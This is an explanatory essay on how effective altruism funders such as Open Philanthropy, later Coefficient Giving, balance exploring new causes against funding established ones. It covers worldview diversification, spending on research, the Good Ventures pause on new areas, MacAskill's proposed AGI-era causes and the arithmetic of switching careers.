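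The other argument is that backing several causes gives a funder a track record that people can judge. A funder with a single long-shot cause might make excellent decisions and never succeed, or make poor ones and get lucky. If it backs ten unrelated causes that each have a 10% chance, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time, but even a good funder would have no successes about a third of the time. Karnofsky expected only a limited benefit, since even ten is a small number of bets and the same people chose all of them.

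Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* that Open Philanthropy would worry less about a grant's cost-effectiveness if the grant added to the organization's knowledge or capacity. This amounts to paying for the value of information.

Karnofsky also gave a rough reason to keep money back for later discoveries. Open Philanthropy might one day find billions of dollars' worth of grants that were five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. This could happen in four ways: it might come to care more about the far future, it might come to care more about animals, a cause such as AI risk might turn out to need much more money, or something might come up that nobody had thought of. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Saved money would then be worth at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as an immediate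 gift to those charities, even if it did no good in any other case. Karnofsky called his conclusion very tentative, and the 10% figures were only an illustration. The fourth possibility is the same idea as Cause X, so the calculation offers a way to estimate the value of waiting for such a cause.

### Can more information settle the split?

*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's late-2025 restatement, mainly argues that worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning they have no obvious shared scale. There are now four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. Coefficient Giving argues that thoughtful people with the same evidence can disagree about which kinds of good matter, and that more information won't resolve the disagreement.

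In 2018, Open Philanthropy described a puzzle that illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a hen year is equally likely to be worth 1% of a human year or only a billionth of one. Measured in human years, a hen year is worth about 0.5% on average, and the cage campaigns beat bed nets by 50 to 1. Measured in hen years, a human year is worth either 100 or a billion, about 500 million on average, and bed nets beat the cage campaigns by 50,000 to 1. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the result depends on the choice of unit, which cannot be settled by studying hens.

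If Coefficient Giving is right that the worldviews are incommensurable, a position it acknowledges is controversial, exploration can help much less with the top-level split than with choices within a worldview. It can still help somewhat, because the worldviews also differ on facts. Whether to work on global health or catastrophic risks depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can prevent it, and research can help answer both questions.

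Giving each cause the same amount every year can also leave a funder with less of everything, as Sempere (2023) shows in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose an extra $1 million would save 300 lives or spare 100 million hens this year, and 200 lives or 200 million hens next year. The funder could move $1 million from hens to health this year and move it back next year. Over the two years, this would save 100 more lives and spare 100 million more hens, so both worldviews should welcome the change.

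In 2018, Open Philanthropy had already suggested part of the answer, which was to treat worldviews as separate agents that could make deals with each other. For instance, the worldview concerned with the long-term future might get extra money if the risk of civilizational collapse was above some level, and give money up if the risk was below another. Each worldview would also have its own standard for when to save money. Saving and borrowing within each budget would fix the example with hens, so the objection counts against fixed yearly budgets more than against diversification.

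Sempere accepts that trading could remove the flaw but regards it as a hack, since the exchange rate would depend on which side bargained harder. He would rather Open Philanthropy estimated the relative value of work in different causes, which he thinks would cost less than $10 million. That would be cheap for such a large funder, but the estimates would raise the puzzle about units. Deals avoid it because each side only has to know how good its own opportunities are. Deals also let exploration affect the top-level split. If researchers find that a catastrophe is more likely than anyone expected, money moves between causes even though nobody's values have changed.

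It is much less clear how to choose fair terms. In 2018, Open Philanthropy hadn't settled on a method. It expected to give at least half its money to improving the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity" such as GiveWell's recommendations. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving still had no precise formula.

### What the early bets produced

Berger's essay covers more than $4 billion of past grants. In 2015, Open Philanthropy began funding the "Yes In My Backyard" (YIMBY) movement, which campaigns for looser zoning rules so developers can build more homes. One grant allowed Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who organized in his spare time, to campaign full-time. He later founded California YIMBY, which helped win a 2025 state law allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transport. The law could lead to hundreds of thousands of extra homes.

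Open Philanthropy also started funding AI safety in 2015, when few people worked on it. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student-run project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work in the field.

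Both cases show how a bet can work as exploration. The first grants were small, and in housing Open Philanthropy increased its support after the early activists proved more influential than it had expected. However, Open Philanthropy picked these successes from its own record, and nobody knows how much would have happened without its money.

One of Berger's largest regrets is that Open Philanthropy missed several chances to fund work on lead poisoning sooner, even though the cause looked very promising in the organization's first investigations. Such a delay after a successful search does the same kind of harm as a study that takes too long.

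Berger used to expect good grants to be either safe and well studied or very risky with a huge potential payoff, and thought the middle was best avoided. Results in policy and scientific research persuaded him that moderately risky grants can compete. Coefficient Giving now also gives less weight to tractability, because it has seen surprising progress on problems that looked hopeless. A short study may reject a good cause because it seems intractable, although tractability is the hardest criterion to judge early.

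### The 2026 budget

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown very fast in 2026, mostly in causes it already knew. It had promised $175 million for the year to GiveWell's recommendations, which GiveWell reported would be a little over 10% of its giving. In July, Coefficient Giving raised the figure more than fivefold (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

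The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money later, from Good Ventures and from other donors. It wants to fund good opportunities while they are cheap and to give charities time to grow. It therefore halved its standard for global health and wellbeing grants. A health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for $100, instead of about $50.

In July Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge. On November 30, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced another $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. The total for 2026 to 2028 is now $4.5 billion, so the surge will last at least three years.

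Berger sees the GiveWell grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, because they are safer and better evidenced than Coefficient Giving's other work in global health. Otis Reid, who leads that work, thinks the comparison of cost-effectiveness already accounts for this. Reid's view seems stronger, since safe and risky health grants can serve the same worldview. In the EA Forum discussion *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, one reader wanted a different kind of variety, with money for other charity evaluators and approaches to development, which would be exploration within a known cause.

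Giving to reduce catastrophic risks has grown just as quickly. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million to $65 million, and then to more than $150 million by September 2026. Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The amounts for GiveWell's recommendations, AI safety and biosecurity already add up to more than that, perhaps because some grants pay out over several years.

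Evidence did play a part in this growth. Berger was at first sceptical of his colleagues' concern about AI, and he says that people who expected rapid progress have predicted events much better than he did. But nearly every fund got a larger budget in 2026, so Coefficient Giving hasn't had to move much money from one worldview to another, and its budget is weak evidence of how it would choose if it had to.

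Coefficient Giving's expectations for the future give it reasons both for and against exploration. Having more money to give makes finding a better cause more valuable, but if transformative AI is only a few years away, there is less time to use the discovery. In its AI work, Coefficient Giving has chosen to move quickly, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

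Coefficient Giving is spending some money on looking for new areas in global health and wellbeing. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) introduces Launchpad Funds, a call for people to start or expand funds that each tackle one neglected problem. Applicants can get $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea for up to two years, and funds that are ready to operate can get $10 million to $50 million or more. The smaller grants let Coefficient Giving learn about a problem before it commits large sums. However, it will favour funds that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors, which gives an advantage to problems that people already understand well enough to draw up a budget.

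## Did effective altruism settle on its causes too early?

Effective altruists have argued since at least 2017 about whether they look hard enough for new causes. In the February 2017 post that led to the debate about slot machines, the author guessed that fewer than 100 people in the movement researched where to give or what to work on. At $50,000 each, doubled to cover support staff, they would cost less than $10 million a year, while Open Philanthropy alone expected to have granted about $100 million in 2016. The author's staff estimates for five organizations add up to only 28 people, so actual research spending may have been well below $10 million.

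The author didn't know the right ratio but suggested a test. Effective altruists think highly of randomized trials as a source of information, yet they had paid for almost none. This suggested that they hadn't yet done all the research that was better value than trials, because otherwise they would have been funding trials by then. One commenter replied that a trial with the power to change anyone's mind can easily cost tens of millions of dollars, so it makes sense only for donors deciding what to do with hundreds of millions. That seems about right on the invented fund's figures. A perfect study costing $20 million pays for itself only if the budget is above $70 million, and one that misses half the time, which is still more informative than most real trials, needs a budget above $120 million.

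Another commenter pointed out that much of the research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects, could count as exploration. For example, a study of how advanced AI might go wrong helps people judge how serious the problem is as well as solve it. Counting this work might have brought the total to $20 million at most. The same commenter thought $10 million was probably too little and $100 million too much, and nobody in the discussion gave a more precise figure.

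The 2022 model recommended putting more than half of all effort into looking for new projects. Its author estimated that the movement spends roughly 9–12% of its resources on cause prioritization. For comparison, the author estimated that Google used 10–30% of the computing power for one early language model on experiments with smaller versions. The author was only 70% confident even in the claim that a single project's possible results follow something like a power law.

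A third estimate, from 2025, counted staff. A team of researchers went through ten organizations and found the equivalent of about 220 full-time people doing prioritization of some kind. About 89% of this work compared options within a single cause, 9% compared causes, and 2% compared particular projects across causes. The figures of 9% and 9–12% look as if they confirm each other, but they measure different things:

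| Estimate | What it counts | What it compares this with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cost of research on where to give or what to work on | Open Philanthropy's grants in 2016 | Under 10% |
| 2022 | Cause prioritization | All the movement's resources | 9–12% |
| 2025 | Staff time spent comparing causes | Staff time spent on any prioritization | 9% |

A rough calculation makes the first and last comparable. At the 2017 price of $100,000 per researcher, the 220 people in the later count would cost $22 million, or 3% of the $750 million or so that Open Philanthropy was giving each year. The 23 or so who compared causes, or projects across causes, would cost about 0.3%. Salaries have risen since 2017, but even at three times the price, this smaller group's share would be below 1%. Grants had grown more than sevenfold since 2016, and research had not kept up.

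Even 9% overstates the share of work that went into comparing causes. About four-fifths of it came from the Global Priorities Institute, an academic group in Oxford that mostly studied underlying questions in philosophy and economics and seldom compared causes by name. Without the institute, the share falls below 2%. About three people had recently been comparing causes at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, but 80,000 Hours had just decided to concentrate on AI, so the team counted all of its research as work within one cause. The team had an interest in the result, since it employed about three of the four people who compared projects across causes.

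A commenter objected that the split depends on how causes are defined. If farmed animals and wild animals are separate causes, a study comparing them becomes cause prioritization. One of the researchers replied that redefining causes this way wouldn't help much. Suppose one group ranks farmed animals against wild animals and another ranks AI safety against biosecurity. Nobody can combine the two rankings to compare wild animals with biosecurity, particularly if the groups use different units and standards of evidence. The reply is convincing, and it means that much careful research can be done without helping anyone choose between the main causes.

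### Accident or judgement?

Low spending on exploration would matter less if the movement had chosen its causes well at the start. Sam Hilton, who ran its London community from 2013 to 2017, had expected research to keep turning up better options. In *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* (2020), Hilton complained that bed nets and AI research were still at the top of everyone's list after nearly a decade. More and more of the people who joined already cared about one of the established causes.

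Hilton scored effective altruism out of ten on five kinds of research. It got 5 for comparing a broad range of causes, 0 for working out what different ethical views would recommend, 2 for advice to people with political power or influence rather than money, 1 for evidence on development beyond randomized trials, and 6 for practical work on the long-term future, for a total of 28%. The scores are Hilton's own impressions, formed without speaking to all the organizations involved.

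The explanation for the gap is more persuasive than the marks. A new research group has to produce good work and persuade donors to act on it, and few donors will pay for research that might point away from their favourite cause. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, started out wanting to compare causes but mostly studied animal welfare, because funders would pay for that. GiveWell planned in both 2018 and 2019 to look beyond its usual kinds of charity, but each time it had too few staff to do all it had planned.

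A researcher at the Global Priorities Institute agreed that surprisingly little was happening but thought Hilton was looking for the wrong thing. Listing causes and adding up the consequences of each soon becomes hopeless. For example, cutting carbon emissions lowers consumption this year and reduces climate damage next year, but it also leaves people with less capital to cope with the remaining damage. Economists therefore build a simplified model of the whole economy and climate and solve for the best policy. This kind of prioritization research doesn't produce a ranking of causes, so a survey like Hilton's can easily miss it. It also needs good estimates of a few crucial quantities, and the researcher accepted that empirical work on these was lacking.

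When CEARCH launched in 2022, it went further than Hilton and attributed effective altruism's focus on its main causes to "historical happenstance". Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired much of the movement, happened to advocate for animals, and early members in Oxford happened to be near the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI risk.

Commenters gave two replies. The first was that people had changed their minds. MacAskill and Karnofsky both moved from global poverty towards the long-term future, and Open Philanthropy grew out of a GiveWell project to consider a wider range of causes. In a later discussion, a philosopher recalled that GiveWell began by examining standard charitable causes such as education. Before settling on global poverty, perhaps too quickly, it dropped several of them because the evidence was poor.

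The second reply was that anyone starting from a few common views would have found the same causes. A donor who wants evidence from randomized trials will end up funding work in poor countries, where money goes further because richer governments have already paid for the cheapest improvements at home. A donor who accepts weaker evidence and cares about animals will find campaigns for farm animals. And a donor willing to bet nearly everything on slightly reducing the chance of a catastrophe will probably arrive at AI risk.

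This is a good answer to the charge that the causes were chosen by accident, but it came after the choice, and a clever person could probably have made a similar case for other causes. It also explains only why the present causes are good. A donor might accept every step and still need a search to find out whether there is something better.

In 2026, a critic on the EA Forum focused on how the movement treats new ideas rather than on its research. A doctor or an engineer may see a problem that nobody at a foundation can see, but has no reliable way to get a funder to consider it. The critic argued that new causes succeed when a major funder takes an interest, when respected outsiders have already adopted them, or when a well-known insider switches to them. The Forum and the essay contests let anyone propose an idea, but nobody has the job of developing a rough idea until a funder can judge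 it. In 2022 the movement offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of itself, but the critic could find no comparable effort to strengthen unfamiliar ideas before people attacked them. The critic proposed small, fast grants and staff whose careers would depend on making discoveries.

A member of the team that runs the Forum disagreed, and named posts that had done well. A post proposing to eradicate the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, probably contributed to the launch of a project to do so. Another, on the dangers of interstellar travel, seems to have got its author a research job. A post about frog welfare was among the most popular of 2025. These examples show that odd ideas can be well received, but all three extended causes that the movement already had, since frogs and screwworms belong to animal welfare and interstellar travel to the study of the long-term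 future. The critic, who had spent years on a topic outside the established causes, answered that a few successes are little evidence of how much money goes to discovery. That is fair, but nobody has a list of the good ideas that funders ignored, so we can only guess how much has been lost.

### When the main funder stops looking

Good Ventures, the movement's largest source of money, stopped exploring new causes for a while. The foundation, which belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, provided most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away. In June 2024, it announced that by default it would enter no new causes in the near term. It would also leave a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Berger (2024) apologized to the affected groups for the unwelcome surprise in *An update from Good Ventures*.

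Good Ventures didn't publish a list of these areas, but people in the field named the welfare of wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might have experiences. These were among the few areas where the movement was still exploring. One commenter who worked on animal welfare thought that stunning shrimp before slaughter was among the most cost-effective ways to help animals, and that donors would consider it only because effective altruists had once been willing to take strange ideas seriously.

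Good Ventures said that adding causes quickly had "stretched us too thin", because each new area took up its leaders' time and energy. It didn't say that the work was poor. Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that money had felt almost unlimited, and that he and his colleagues had wrongly assumed everything else was too. He felt responsible for whatever he funded, and would rather give up some potential good than go on defending grants he wasn't convinced by.

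The usual calculation of the value of information counts only the financial cost of a study. A funder also has to understand a new cause, defend its choice publicly and handle disputes within the field. A $1 million programme may need nearly as much of this attention as a $100 million one. A funder short of attention will therefore be tempted to drop small and unfamiliar areas first, although these are often where it has the most to learn.

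The decision also shows the danger of relying on one funder. Suppose each funder has a one-in-five chance of backing a strange idea. A single funder would leave 80% of such ideas without money, while five funders deciding independently would leave only about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). Funders in the movement know each other and often think alike, so the real gain would be smaller. One commenter noted that having more funders also makes it harder to stop projects that would embarrass or harm the movement. By the same arithmetic, a bad idea's chance of being funded rises from 20% to 67%.

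Someone suggested that Good Ventures give a lump sum to an independent organization, which could then fund whatever it liked. This would protect funding for the ideas if Good Ventures later changed its mind. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his staff told him that critics would still hold him responsible for what the organization funded. People in San Francisco already blamed him for supporting a district attorney he hadn't voted for, because of an earlier grant to a group that later backed the man.

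Other donors filled part of the gap. The Navigation Fund promised to support Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026, though other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding. On 1 October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider grants on digital minds. It would also look case by case at more proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term strategy. He didn't mention wild animals or invertebrates. He thought the change was modest, partly because Open Philanthropy was directing more money from other donors, who have their own preferences. Their money makes the movement less dependent on one couple, but Open Philanthropy can't freely move it to whatever cause its staff think best.

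### MacAskill's longer list

In the same month, MacAskill published an essay urging effective altruists to take on a much wider range of problems. He thought the movement should help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert, at lower cost. He disagreed both with people in AI safety who saw the movement as a relic that had done its job by spotting the importance of AI early, and with those who wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare.

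He kept the established causes and added eleven areas, including the character that AI systems should have, their welfare and rights, AI-powered persuasion, the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, and the rules for settling space. He wanted about 15% of people in the movement to work mainly outside the established causes, rising to 30% or more over time. He also wanted at least half to keep in mind that they might move to one of the new areas within a few years.

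He argued for the new areas partly because they were neglected. By his account, someone starting out in technical AI safety could earn around $1 million a year including shares, and training programmes already brought in plenty of recruits, but hardly anyone was preparing people to work on AI rights. He thought the new areas together mattered at least as much as technical AI safety and biosecurity. He also suspected that people who say they put the movement's principles first sometimes use this as an excuse to keep the causes they already have.

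How much exploring this would involve is debatable. Most of the additions depend on the prediction that AI will soon transform the world, and the researchers who counted staff in 2025 might have put nearly all of them under one cause. But digital minds fit the historical argument for Cause X better than anything from the prizes or CEARCH's list. If AI systems can suffer, people may be about to disregard suffering on a very large scale, as past generations did.

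MacAskill conceded that the new areas can't yet use many people. They have few organizations or fellowships, as was true of AI risk and biosecurity around 2014. He expected a period in which a few people would build these institutions while most pursued other careers and watched for a chance to switch. Even if the arguments for the new areas are good, a larger share of the movement can't move into them at once.

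Another commenter worried that some of these problems may be impossible to solve in time without a decades-long pause in AI development. For example, we may need to understand consciousness before we can know how to treat AI systems. The commenter thought people who build careers on such problems could come to exaggerate their own solutions and resist calls for a pause. MacAskill replied that the aim should be to make things better, not to solve them completely. He thought that stretching a period of explosive AI progress from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. His reply addresses what is achievable, but new causes could still become as entrenched as the old ones.

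### Reasons to stay put

There is a good case for sticking to one cause. A researcher may need years to learn a field, meet the right people and build a reputation. One of Hilton's commenters said that the movement has few "great generic researchers" who can change topic at short notice. Specialists can also compare similar projects. A team that has worked on malaria for ten years is far more likely to notice a flaw in a malaria trial than a generalist who has studied the subject for a week.

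Committing to a cause can even be a way of exploring it. Karnofsky (2014), in *The Importance of Committing to Causes*, reported that the projects Open Philanthropy could find depended heavily on how interested it seemed. People bring their best plans to a funder that is clearly ready to spend a lot, rather than one that might spend a moderate amount. If he was right, many brief investigations will make many causes seem to have fewer good projects than they do, and a funder has to commit to some causes before it can judge them properly. This is an expensive way to learn, and a funder can't do it for hundreds of causes at once.

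Switching causes is harder to justify when less time remains. Suppose someone has T useful years left and needs k years to become as productive in a new cause as in the old one. If she achieves nothing while she learns, switching does more good only when the new cause is more than T/(T − k) times as good. With three years of learning and twenty years left, the new cause has to be 18% better. With ten years left it has to be 43% better, and with five, two and a half times as good. People who expect AI to transform the world within five years therefore have a serious reason to carry on with what they already do well.

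MacAskill accepted that the new areas are worth less if AGI arrives within about three years, though he thought they would still be worth something. But he also expected rapid change to alter which problems matter most, and feared that people would respond too slowly. The same events that leave less time to use a discovery could also widen the gap between the best cause and a person's current one. It is hard to say in general which effect is bigger. However, the time it takes to learn a new cause isn't fixed, which supports his request that people prepare to move before they need to. Someone who has already read widely about digital minds might need one year of learning instead of three, and with five years left she could switch for a cause only 25% better than her current one.
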